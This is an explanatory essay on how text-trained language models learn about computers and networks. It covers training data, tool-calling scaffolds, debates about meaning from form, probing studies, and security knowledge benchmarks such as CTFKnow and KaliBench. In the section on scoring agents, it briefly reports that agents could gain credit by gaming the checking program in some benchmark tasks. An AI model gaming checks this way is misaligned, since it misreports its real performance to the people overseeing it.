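# What language models learn about computers and networks from text, and what they can do with it without tools

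## What a text-trained model has read, and what counts as acting

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). The software around it picks one, appends it and repeats. Developers train these models mainly on written material, and a good deal of it concerns computers and networks because the people who run them write a lot down. The resulting model can explain how a web server answers a request, or list the usual reasons a printer disappears from an office network, although it has never operated either. The extent of this knowledge, and how effectively a model can act on it once it can run commands, matter to both system administration and computer security, since much of what helps a person repair a network is also useful for breaking into one.

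In next-token training, the developer gives the model the beginning of a passage from the collection and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to that token. In base 2, the penalty is one bit for a probability of one half and about ten bits for a probability of one in a thousand. An optimization procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. For example, a passage from a manual for the database program PostgreSQL might break off just before the number of the port on which the program listens by default. The number is 5432, and a model whose parameters encode it receives a lower penalty than a model that spreads its probability over all numbers. The model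 learns facts this way, as a by-product of better prediction, though scholars dispute whether the result counts as understanding.

### The written record of computers

Some of the text is authoritative. Engineers publish the rules by which machines on the internet exchange data in numbered documents known as RFCs. The text assembled for a security model in *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) includes 9,674 RFC entries (about 203 million tokens), 7,608 manual pages for Unix commands, 5,335 command summaries, and more than 194,000 short advisories from the US National Vulnerability Database. Anyone can download this material, but a given commercial model may have read more or less of it. The *RedSage* team also ran a classifier over FineWeb, a large cleaned copy of web pages. It marked only about half a percent of the tokens as related to security, but that still came to roughly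 90 billion.

Source code takes up far more room. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model whose parameters the company has released, code makes up 35 percent of the 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, and training went through the code collection more than twice on average. The Stack v2, a public dataset of code from the hosting site GitHub, spans 619 programming languages according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025). Besides teaching a model to program, code contains details that manuals rarely include. The source of a database server, for example, contains the error messages the server can print and the conditions under which it prints them. Dataset builders also add prose about code. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) includes the design proposals for the Python language, which often put explanations next to examples.

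Configuration files and logs are more likely to be filtered out. Reflection's engineers cut back markup and configuration formats, which they judged overrepresented, and removed hexadecimal dumps, tables of metrics and the recorded outputs of programming notebooks. This is sensible, because such material is repetitive and a model learns little from it per token. It also leaves the collection with proportionally less machine output and more of what people write for and about machines. Log lines and error messages still get in because people paste them into requests for help. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes that question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange are a standard part of training collections, and a thread with an accepted answer links a symptom to a remedy that worked for somebody.

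Recorded terminal sessions come closest to a transcript of a person operating a computer. A terminal is the text window where a user types commands, and a shell is the program that interprets them. The recording tool asciinema saves a session as plain text. In an example from *Neural Computers* (2026), the first line gives the screen size and the shell, and each row after it gives a time in fractions of a second and the characters that appeared at that moment. The recordings are accurate, but the sessions people choose to record are not representative. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which turns such recordings into test tasks, describes most of them as planned showcases with little real debugging, and its pipeline then removes the remaining typos and failed attempts.

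Write-ups of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks preserve more of the failures. A CTF task is a deliberately flawed practice system containing a hidden string of text, the flag, which participants produce to prove that they got in. They often publish write-ups of how they solved a task. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) collected 6,188 of these, covering 4,610 tasks from 543 competitions, and found that they included early exploration, attempted commands and debugging as well as the final solution. But participants write them after succeeding, so they presumably leave out many dead ends.

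### Text alone as a stage of training

Few people now use a model trained only to predict text. Training starts with pretraining, a long run of next-token prediction over the whole collection. Midtraining continues on a smaller, more selective mixture, which for the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) was 100 billion tokens. In post-training, the developer turns the result into a usable product, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

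Training in tool use (calling programs that return their results to the model as text) used to happen almost entirely in post-training. *MidTool* (2026) moves it earlier, into midtraining, and Reflection did something similar with Beam. Its engineers collected manual pages, the help text built into commands, and support threads with accepted answers, and made new question-and-answer pairs from the threads. They also produced exercises, each with a prepared workspace, a hidden test and a reference solution, which they ran to confirm that the exercise worked. In post-training, a short phase of worked examples taught the syntax of tool calls. Four weeks of reinforcement learning followed, with more than 100 million attempts at tasks in mathematics, programming, terminal work and other fields. Anthropic also trains for particular tools. It explains in *How tool use works* that it optimized its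 Claude models on thousands of successful trajectories (full records of an agent's steps and the responses it received) that used the exact request formats it publishes for running shell commands and editing files.

"Text alone" therefore describes a stage of training or a test condition, and seldom a whole product. Switching off a released model's tools stops it from running commands, but its parameters keep whatever they absorbed while the model had tools. A high score on a closed-book test, which the model must answer without tools, search or code execution, is thus weaker evidence about what a model can learn from text when it comes from a current product than when it comes from a model that has only been pretrained.

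### General knowledge, system behavior and local state

An employee might write to a model without tools about an ordinary fault, such as an office computer that cannot reach the company's database.

General knowledge consists of written facts that hold for many machines. A model that has read the standards and manuals can use it to list what a connection requires, without knowing anything about the office. The office computer must translate the database server's name into a numerical address, and a network path to that address must exist. A program on the server must be accepting connections on the right port, a number that distinguishes one service from another on the same machine. The database must then accept the user's name and password.

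Knowledge of system behavior is knowledge of how a system responds to an action. If the server is switched on but no program is listening on the port, an attempt to connect normally fails at once with a message that the server refused the connection. If a firewall silently discards the traffic, the office computer waits for a while and then reports a timeout. A password error means that the name, the path and the port all worked. Manuals and support threads describe these patterns too, but to use them the model also has to work out what an action would do to a system in a particular condition, and errors can accumulate over several actions.

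Local state covers the facts about one machine or network at the present moment, such as whether the database service is running or whether someone changed the server's address over the weekend. No training text contains these facts, so a larger collection or a better model would not supply them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains language world models, which are language models that predict what an environment would return after an action. When the task is to predict the exact output of a terminal, the prompt has to provide the local state, so it gives a snapshot of the machine and the current contents of the screen before the keystrokes. The model then predicts the output using what it has learned about how systems behave.

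The server that runs the model is also local state. A language model receives tokens and returns probabilities, and its input doesn't include the server's address, free memory or other running programs unless someone puts them there. Without them, a text-trained model asked for its own network address can at best decline to answer and at worst invent a plausible one. Tools do not necessarily supply this information, because a command reveals the state of the machine on which it runs. According to Anthropic, most tool calls run in the customer's own application, while a few tools, such as web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers. Even there, the machine executing the command may not be the one computing the model's next token.

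In the office example, the model can use its list of causes to write questions for the employee, such as what the exact error message is, whether other computers can reach the database, which database product it is, and what has changed since it last worked. Each reply adds information about the office's own systems and shortens the list. If the error is "connection refused" and every other computer has the same trouble, the most likely cause is a stopped service on the server, followed by a firewall that rejects connections.

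Employees cannot answer some questions about a server from memory. An employee may be sure that a service is running because it was running yesterday. A configuration file may name one port while the service, which nobody has restarted since the last edit, still listens on another. Only a command run on the server will show whether the service is running and which port it is using.

### Output and action

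So far the model has only produced text, and the database is still unreachable. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." A model can describe sending an email or restarting a service, but nothing changes until a person or a program carries it out. If the employee copies a suggested command into a terminal, the employee has acted on the model's advice.

Whether a model's output counts as an action depends on the system around the model. A command to restart a server is only a suggestion when it appears in a chat window, but the same text restarts the server if a script extracts commands from the model's replies and executes them. Assessing what a model can do to a network therefore requires knowing what reads its output.

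### One tool call, step by step

The software that usually does the reading is called a scaffold, or harness. It passes the model's commands to tools, returns the results, manages memory and sets limits. An agent is a model working in repeated steps with its scaffold and tools. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the dominant way to give a text-only model control over a computer is a single tool that runs arbitrary shell commands. Suppose the office's administrator sets up such a tool on the database server. The scaffold adds the tool's name, purpose and required request format to the prompt. A call then works as follows.

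1. The model writes a structured request that names the tool and contains a command to report the status of the database service. Its reply ends there, with a signal that it is waiting for a result.
2. The scaffold reads the request, checks it against whatever rules the administrator has set, and hands the command to the shell.
3. The server runs the command. The output states that the service stopped forty minutes ago, and the last line of its log complains that no space is left on the disk.
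4. The scaffold adds this output to the conversation and sends the whole exchange, from the employee's first message onwards, back to the model.
5. The model continues the text, either with another request or with an answer for the employee.

Anthropic and Cohere, another developer of language models, document the same cycle. In Anthropic's version it repeats for as long as the model's replies end in a tool request. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) expresses the cycle in notation. At step $t$ the agent observes the terminal output $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ with a probability that depends on the history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. The parameters stay fixed throughout, so the model has "learned" that the disk is full only in the sense that the text it is continuing now includes a line to that effect. If the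 scaffold drops that line to save room, the model no longer has that information.

Terminals suit text-trained models because nearly everything they return is already text. *Terminal Agents*, a survey by Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), lists ordinary output, error messages, exit codes (numbers that show whether a command succeeded), logs and differences between versions of a file. On a graphical desktop, the model would have to infer much of the same information from pictures.

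The repair takes several more calls. The model requests a list of the largest files and finds a directory of old backups. Deleting them would free disk space but can't be undone, so a careful administrator will have set the scaffold to require a person's approval first. Once there is space, the model requests a restart of the service and checks its status again. The office computer might still fail to connect even if the status is healthy, so someone has to try the connection from that computer, where the agent has no tool.

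### How researchers score agents

Researchers test agents on capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which are contained and have an unambiguous proof of success. For operations that involve several machines, they use a cyber range, a simulated network where an agent can move from one computer to the next without harming anyone. They rarely test agents on working office networks.

The usual score is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Researchers repeat each task because a model's output varies between attempts. *FACET* (2026) ran three attempts per task, checked each outcome with a program, and reported the mean. Another convention counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which gives much higher scores. An agent with a 30 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 66 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three. Agents can also get credit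 by gaming the checking program. Bin and colleagues cite an audit of five terminal-agent benchmarks in which this was possible in 16 percent of the tasks.

A pass rate measures the performance of the whole agent. The standard way to find out what one part contributes is an ablation, in which researchers add or remove that part, hold everything else constant, and measure the change. For example, they can run the same model on the same tasks with and without the command tool. They can also keep the model and change the scaffold, which can have a large effect. On one benchmark in Bin and colleagues' survey, the choice of scaffold was associated with a gap of 18 points.

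## Arguments about what text alone can teach

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument against learning meaning from text in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a file, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents behind them, which concern something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs $(e, i)$ of expressions and intents, and define understanding as getting from $e$ to $i$. Because a model trained on next-token prediction receives only the expressions, they conclude that it cannot learn the relation, however much text it receives.

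In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages over an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is good at statistics and in time predicts B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot build one, since it doesn't know which objects "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It can only reply with the kind of praise B used to send. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus has no useful advice.

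The bear example is weaker now than when Bender and Koller wrote it. They gave A's plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" A current model would very likely give sensible advice, because its training text covers bears and sticks at length, while the octopus had only two people's chat to learn from. A model can therefore give useful replies to new questions without contact with the things discussed. The coconut is a harder case, because no amount of chat would enable the octopus to pick a coconut out of a row of objects.

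### Replies about meaning

Some critics reject the definition. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets its meaning largely from its role among other concepts. People would still recognize a postage stamp if it were made of glass or existed only online, because they identify it by its connection with payment, letters and delivery. Text reflects such connections because the people who wrote it had them in mind. On this account, a model that correctly relates "port", "listening" and "refused" already has a good part of what those words mean. Piantadosi and Hill accept that contact with the world adds something, and that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut.

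Others keep the idea of reference, the link between a word and a thing, but deny that it requires contact with the thing. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence wrongly crediting him with Gödel's incompleteness proof. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano. It refers to him because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. A model's words might refer in the same way, though Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled whether a model belongs to such a community. This reply has less practical value than it seems to, since Luke refers to Peano while being wrong about him. A model could likewise refer to an office's database server by name and know nothing about its condition.

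Researchers disagree about whether a model trained only on text can understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers who answered a 2022 survey agreed that such a model could, in some non-trivial sense. The paper also describes the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's proposal to treat the question as empirical and examine the representations inside models. Computer programs are well suited to this because running a program shows exactly what it does.

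### What can be recovered from program text

Bender and Koller apply their argument to programs too. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. They think it would fail, since the code does not include instructions for running it. Colleagues pointed out that real code collections contain unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of code gives the expected result. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could benefit from the tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them.

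*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this disagreement. A software test typically contains an assertion, a line stating that two expressions have the same value at that point in the program. Programmers mostly write assertions that hold, so a large collection of them contains information about what expressions evaluate to. The paper idealizes such a collection as an oracle that the learner can query any number of times. Given two expressions and the program text around them, the oracle returns 1 if their values are equal there and 0 otherwise. The learner must convert each expression into a representation. A second procedure, without access to the oracle, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions are equal in any given context.

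The learner can give equal expressions the same representation in any language where an expression has the same value wherever it may legally appear, as 2+6 does in arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until the oracle reports one equal to the expression, then uses that string's position in the order as the representation. The searches for 2+6 and 4+4 stop at the same string, so both expressions get the same number. Every search ends, because it will reach the expression itself if it finds no equal string earlier. This would be extremely slow, but the proof only concerns what is possible.

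The guarantee fails for ordinary programs, because they have variables whose values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that are identical except for a hidden constant $M$, which is either a whole number or infinite. Programs in each language test whether a visible number $n$ is less than $M$. If $M$ is infinite, the answer is always "true". Suppose the learner queries the oracle for various $n$ up to 1,000 and gets "true" every time. A language with $M = 1{,}001$ would have given the same answers, but its test is false from $n = 1{,}001$ onwards. However many queries the learner makes, some finite $M$ is larger than every $n$ it has tried, so it can't tell whether $M$ is infinite.

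This result is weaker evidence about language models than it may seem. The definition allows no errors, so a learner fails if it is wrong about a single number, even one that no program will ever use. It also covers only programs that take no user input and read no settings from the surrounding machine. The paper notes that if $n$ has a known maximum, the learner can find $M$ by repeated halving, with a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of that maximum. However, the learner has an advantage over a real model because it chooses its own queries and receives true answers, which is closer to using a tool than to reading. A model in training gets whatever assertions people happened to write.

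### Program state inside a trained model

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested whether next-token training can teach a model what programs do. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their version had an 8-by-8 grid and five operations: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations. Each training text showed five starting grids, the final grid for each, and then the program that produced the final grids, but none of the grids in between. They trained a standard 350-million-parameter model from scratch on these texts. After training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new grid pairs.

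The experimenters then looked for the missing intermediate grids inside the model. As the model wrote a program, they recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute. They trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to use these activations to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. Probe accuracy rose during the second half of training and correlated closely with the model's ability to write correct programs.

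A probe's accuracy can mislead, however, because the probe might compute the program's states itself. The activations could contain only a list of the operations so far, which the probe learns to execute. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the operations mean, for example making "turn right" turn the robot left. They reran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to find the new states in the original activations. If the activations held only a list, the new probes should have done as well as the original ones.

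| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five operations reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes did worse in every case, which suggests that the activations represent something about the robot's state, though it is hard to say how much. The most powerful probe lost only about six points when every operation had a different meaning, so a good part of its accuracy probably comes from its own learning.

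The experiment still answers one of Bender and Koller's points, because an ordinary model learned from input-output examples without any special components for interpreting them. It does not test learning from code alone, because every program came with its inputs and outputs. The programs also had no loops or conditions, and a real operating system has far more states than a small grid. Other researchers have since measured how well larger models predict the output of real programs.

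### A terminal is already text

"Climbing towards NLU" imagines an octopus that learns language only from the messages two people send over an undersea cable, and argues that it couldn't help one of them build a coconut catapult. The octopus would do better on a cable between an administrator and a remote server, because that cable carries the administrator's keystrokes and the server's replies, which are nearly everything the administrator sees. A description of a catapult doesn't contain the catapult, but a transcript of a terminal session contains the session's actual input and output. Similarly, a restart command printed in a manual has the same characters that a shell accepts.

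The training data of *Qwen-AgentWorld* relies on this fact. Each terminal record pairs keystrokes with the text the terminal returned. The developers collected these records from public sources and from machines they ran themselves. They also converted phone and desktop screens to text by listing the elements on the screen instead of storing pixels.

Bender and Koller count computer file systems among the things that communicative intents can be about, and they accept that a model might learn meaning from text combined with data that connects it to its subject. Transcripts with real outputs arguably qualify. A model also doesn't need to capture everything about a computer to predict what a terminal will show. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. For someone restarting a database,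 for example, the voltages in a memory chip seldom matter.

A memory chip that occasionally flips a bit can crash a program, and the error message will point to the program. A programming mistake could produce the same message, so the text doesn't distinguish the two causes. A technician may have to swap the chip and wait to see whether the crashes stop.

Timing is another gap. In the records for *Qwen-AgentWorld*, each terminal action includes a duration, and one example shows what a download has printed after three seconds. That output depends on the connection speed, which can change from minute to minute. When two programs write to the same file, the final contents may depend on which one finishes a few milliseconds later. A timestamped recording shows only one run, and the next may turn out differently.

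Some behavior of computers and networks is never written down. A network device may depart from the published standard in a way its maker hasn't documented, or a company may depend on a script whose author left years ago. A model can guess from similar devices and scripts, and the guess may be good, but the model can't check it by reading more if nobody has written about that device or script.

### Guessing an address

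An office printer's network address is usually an unwritten fact of this kind, and simple enough to give the limit as a number. Let $X$ be a piece of local state with $N$ equally likely values, and let $G$ be the value a model names. If neither the training text nor the prompt bears on $X$, then $G$ is statistically independent of $X$, and

$$P(G = X) = \sum_x P(G = x)\,P(X = x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x P(G = x) = \frac{1}{N}.$$

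The last step assumes that the model always names one of the $N$ candidates. The calculation does not depend on the model's size, how much text it was trained on, or how it chooses among the candidates.

A common kind of small office network has 254 addresses available for devices. If a printer on the network is equally likely to have any of them, a model without further information has a 1/254 chance, or about 0.4 percent, of naming the right one. Eight yes/no observations are always enough to find the address. The first could establish whether it is in the lower half of the range, which leaves 127 candidates. Further halvings leave at most 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Seven observations would not always be enough, because seven yes/no answers can distinguish only $2^7 = 128$ cases.

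The observations have to be well chosen. Checking one address at a time could take up to 253 attempts, and about 127 on average, while a person who reads the address off the printer's settings page supplies it in one step. The advantage of observing over guessing grows with the number of unknowns. For two printers at different addresses, the chance of guessing both falls to 1 in 64,262 ($254 \times 253$), but sixteen well-chosen yes/no observations are still enough to find both.

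Real addresses are rarely equally likely, so reading does help here. If half of all administrators put the printer at one of the same ten addresses, each equally popular, a model that had read about the habit could guess right about 5 percent of the time. Information in the prompt helps in the same way. If the employee remembers that the address ends in a number from 200 to 209, the model has a one in ten chance of guessing right. General knowledge can narrow the candidates, but identifying the right one takes information from the office.

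Finding the hidden constant in the work of Merrill and colleagues is a similar problem, except that the constant has no upper bound. The printer's address does have one, so finding it is computationally trivial, and only access to the network is missing. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, compares a language model with a thermostat. A language model by itself has a far richer model of the world than the thermostat's very crude one, but it lacks the thermostat's temperature sensor and switch.

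### The work done in one pass

A model can also fail when the prompt contains every relevant fact. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, produces each token by passing its input once through a fixed stack of layers. The amount of computation depends on the size of the model and the length of the text, not on how hard the question is.

Checksums illustrate this. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents and used to detect changes. The SHA-256 method is public, and a model may well have read its full specification. But for a one-megabyte file, the method repeats a mixing step just over a million times, each time starting from the previous result. A model with perhaps a hundred layers cannot carry out a million dependent steps in a single pass unless there is a shortcut, and nobody has published one.

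Written-out reasoning extends the limit because each pass can build on the tokens from earlier passes. A thousand tokens of reasoning allow a thousand passes in sequence. *Qwen-AgentWorld* relies on this by having the model reason at length before it predicts an output. In one of its examples, an agent runs a Python script, and the model predicts an out-of-memory error by working through array sizes and memory use.

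Long calculations remain error-prone. If each of a thousand steps is correct with probability 0.999 and errors are independent, the whole calculation is correct only about 37 percent of the time. For the million steps of the checksum, the chance is practically zero, while an ordinary program computes the same value in a fraction of a second. More reasoning also doesn't help the model guess the printer's address. Everything the model writes comes from text that is independent of the address, so its guess still has a 1 in 254 chance of being right.

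### Competent agents and world models

If an agent does well at many long tasks, it must in some sense have learned how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this claim. Here a world model is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. Each of these, written $p$ below, is the chance that a particular action takes the environment from one particular state to another. An agent in their sense receives a goal made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind it must succeed with at least $1 - \delta$ times the probability that the best possible agent would achieve. Anyone who can observe how such an agent chooses can then calculate an estimate of each $p$ whose error is at most

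$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method gives the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two ways. Suppose we want to know how often restarting a crashed service brings it back. The agent can aim for at most $k$ successes in a fixed number of restarts or for more than $k$, and its first action commits it to one of these. A competent agent usually picks the more likely option. As $k$ rises, its choice switches near the typical number of successes, so the switching point gives an estimate of the probability that a restart works. If the true probability is one half, $n$ is 101 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.075.

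The proof assumes a finite environment whose probabilities do not change, in which every state can be reached from every other and the agent sees the full state. Few office networks meet these conditions, because a command shows only a small part of a machine and colleagues change settings without notice. The proof also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, while software usually picks a language model's tokens partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half, and to environments that the agent only partly observes.

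The theorem has limits. Richens and colleagues show that an agent whose goals all end with its very next action can be optimal without a world model. An agent with a limited horizon may also know little about rare transitions, because the possible error in its estimate of a small probability is large relative to that probability. On a computer, rare events include some of the most damaging ones, such as a disk failing in the middle of an update.

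The theorem's main limitation for text-trained models is that it assumes the agent is already competent. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent became competent, so it gives no estimate of how much of a world model reading can supply. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent with a world model will be competent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites the result when arguing that an agent able to predict an environment's responses can in principle do no worse than one that cannot. That may be true, but Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can learn a world model and still fail through bad planning.

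It does follow that an agent can reliably achieve long sequences of goals on a network only if its choices reflect how that network behaves. If the agent cannot learn this in advance, Richens and colleagues expect it to need to do some learning during the task, at a speed limited by how fast the environment responds.

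## Closed-book tests of knowledge about systems and networks

Most closed-book tests are multiple choice, so they test recognition: the model has to pick the right answer from options in the prompt. Questions without options test recall. Recall matters more in the office example, because an employee whose computer can't reach the database doesn't give the model a list of possible causes to choose from.

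### Recognition and recall

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, tested how well models recognize and recall the same facts. To build their test, CTFKnow, they started with over 10,000 write-ups of CTF tasks and kept the 1,084 that had at least 30 lines, described the task, and did not depend on images or outside links. OpenAI's GPT-4 extracted up to two points of technical knowledge from each, typically a situation, a method that works in it and an example. DeepSeek-V2.5 rated how well each point matched its write-up, and the researchers kept only points with the top rating. GPT-4 then wrote a question with four options for each point. After DeepSeek checked the answers, 1,996 questions remained. Ji and colleagues also made an open version of each question by deleting the options and changing "which of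 the below" to "what".

GPT-4 Turbo graded the open answers by comparing each one with a reference answer, accepting only those that would have the same effect as the reference without any changes.

| | Choosing an answer | Supplying an answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.83% | 50.70% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.52% | 36.82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.87% | 51.90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.21% | 35.37% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79.16% | 30.36% |
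| Five student players | 63.33% | 32.66% |

The students were undergraduates who compete in CTFs. Each had two hours to answer a random sample of 90 single-choice and 30 open questions, an average of one minute each, so their scores partly reflect speed.

Lucky guesses explain little of the gap between the columns. Suppose a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions correctly and picks at random among four options for the rest. Its score is then $s = k + (1-k)/4$, which gives $k = (4s-1)/3$. For GPT-4o, $k$ is about 84 percent, so guessing accounts for only 4 of the 37 points it lost when the options were removed.

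The design of the questions probably explains more. Ji and colleagues told GPT-4 to give the wrong options "very obvious mistakes", to avoid disputes about the answer, so a model could often find the right option by ruling out the others. On the open questions, the grader has only one reference answer and may reject a good alternative. For example, one question is about how to find out whether certain files exist when the system reports only success or failure, and several sequences of commands would work. The difference between what these models recognize and what they can recall is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

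Even so, the open questions showed a larger gap between Llama 3 and GPT-4o. Llama 3 came within two points of GPT-4o on multiple choice but fell 14 points behind when it had to supply the answer. Anyone choosing a model for advice from the multiple-choice scores would have considered them equals. The open questions were also harder when the original task was harder. GPT-4o answered nearly 80 percent correctly for the easiest tasks and about 45 percent for the hardest.

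None of the five models is newer than August 2024, so the scores are now history.

### Which knowledge is missing

A total score doesn't show which topics a model is weak in. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, designed CSEBenchmark to find out. They compiled 345 knowledge points from three public study guides for security workers. Practitioners labeled 121 of these factual, which a person has to memorize, such as the status codes a web server returns. They labeled 136 conceptual, which require understanding how something works, such as encrypted connections. The other 88 are procedural and take practice, such as using Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. GPT-4 Turbo wrote multiple-choice questions from reference material on each point, and 11,050 remained after people checked and corrected them.

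Wang and colleagues scored the test in a way that makes guessing almost useless. They put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn, ran every arrangement five times, and counted a question as correct only if all 20 responses were right. They were more lenient with prompts, trying three styles with most models and keeping the best result for each question.

GPT-4o scored highest, at 85.42 percent. It got about 95 percent on both factual and conceptual questions but 82 percent on procedural ones. The difference was larger for small models. A 3-billion-parameter version of Llama scored about 80 percent on factual questions and 43 percent on procedural ones.

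The overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions. Longer reference material produced more questions, so the procedural points, about a quarter of all points, account for 72 percent of the questions. Twelve points on programming and web technology account for 43 percent, so the results for individual points are more informative. On 241 of the 345 points, at least one model answered every question correctly. On 29 points no model reached 80 percent, and 24 of those are procedural. They include SQL (the language for querying databases), a set of Windows commands, Wireshark, and several programs for recovering evidence from disks and memory. The models did well on everyday commands such as ping, which tests whether another machine responds, and grep, which searches text.

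Wang and colleagues suggest that specialized programs appear less often in training text, which is plausible, though the scores alone can't establish it. They also found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 80.62 percent, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, scored 84.92 percent. They take this as a sign that reasoning may not make up for facts a model can't recall. But the comparison is uneven, because they tested R1 with only one prompt style and reported V3's best score from three.

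R1, from January 2025, was the newest of the twelve models. For most of the others, the training text ended in 2023.

### Writing an exact command

Commands are a strict test of recall, because a nearly correct command may not run at all. For example, `dos2unix -n old.txt new.txt` converts a text file from DOS line endings to Unix ones. The `-n` option makes the program write a new file instead of changing the old one. The file names are positional arguments, so their order determines which file the program reads and which it writes. A person who knows which program to use can still get the option or the order wrong.

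*KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) separated these two kinds of knowledge. It used Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with a large collection of security programs. Models received 5,000 requests in plain English, covering 1,642 programs, and had to answer each with one command. A script split each command into its parts and compared them with a reference, without running the command. It allowed for options that have two spellings or can come in any order.

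Each model took the test under three conditions. In the first, it was given only the request. In the second, it was also given the names of 20 programs, including the right one. In the third, it had the official documentation for those programs as well. The averages below cover 24 configurations of models with downloadable parameters, three of which Li and colleagues had trained on similar examples. The last row is the second divided by the first.

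| | Request only | With 20 program names | With names and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right program | 72.0% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Entire command correct | 22.3% | 28.3% | 73.1% |
| Entire command correct, given the right program | 31% | 30% | 77% |

The list of names nearly solved the problem of choosing a program, but it did not help with the arguments. When a model had the right program, it completed the command correctly about three times in ten, with or without the list. Documentation raised that to almost eight in ten. Some of the remaining errors may be due to missing text, because Li and colleagues cut off documentation that was too long for the prompt.

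Models typically made small mistakes, such as writing an option's name in the singular when the program expects the plural, combining the short form of an option with the long one, or making up a long form for a program that has only short ones. These names are conventions that can't be worked out just from understanding what a program does. This may be why reading the manual in training helps much less than having it in the prompt. RedSage, the security model whose training text included thousands of manual pages, got 19.7 percent of commands entirely right from the request alone, while Qwen3, a general model of the same size and family, got 18.3 percent. With the documentation in the prompt, RedSage got 67.2 percent right and Qwen3 got 73.1 percent. The two models also differ in their later training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the manual pages, but the effect of having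 the documentation in the prompt is far larger than the difference between the models.

Documentation also mattered more than size. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoned before answering, documentation raised its score from 20.9 to 80.9 percent. The best downloadable model without documentation, GLM-5.2, scored 41.3 percent, though it has over 90 times as many parameters.

Li and colleagues also tested newer commercial systems, giving them only the request. GPT-5.6-Sol got 61.68 percent of the commands entirely right, so recall of exact syntax has improved a great deal. Because it is a released product, training with tools may explain part of the improvement. Claude Opus 5 answered only 3,675 of the 5,000 requests. It got 59.89 percent of those right, or 44.02 percent if missing answers count as wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that safety restrictions explain the difference. If so,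 the higher figure is closer to what the model knows, while the lower one measures what the product will do for a user. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 51.68 percent by the stricter count, but it adds a scaffold to its model, GPT-5.5, so its result doesn't measure the model alone.

All of these scores may be somewhat too low. Several programs can often do the same job, and the script marks a working command as wrong if it uses a different program from the reference.

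Command syntax is general knowledge, unlike a particular printer's address, and Kali's documentation is public. Many of the models had probably read it but couldn't reproduce it precisely. Putting the relevant page in the prompt fixes much of this problem, and the model doesn't need access to any machine.

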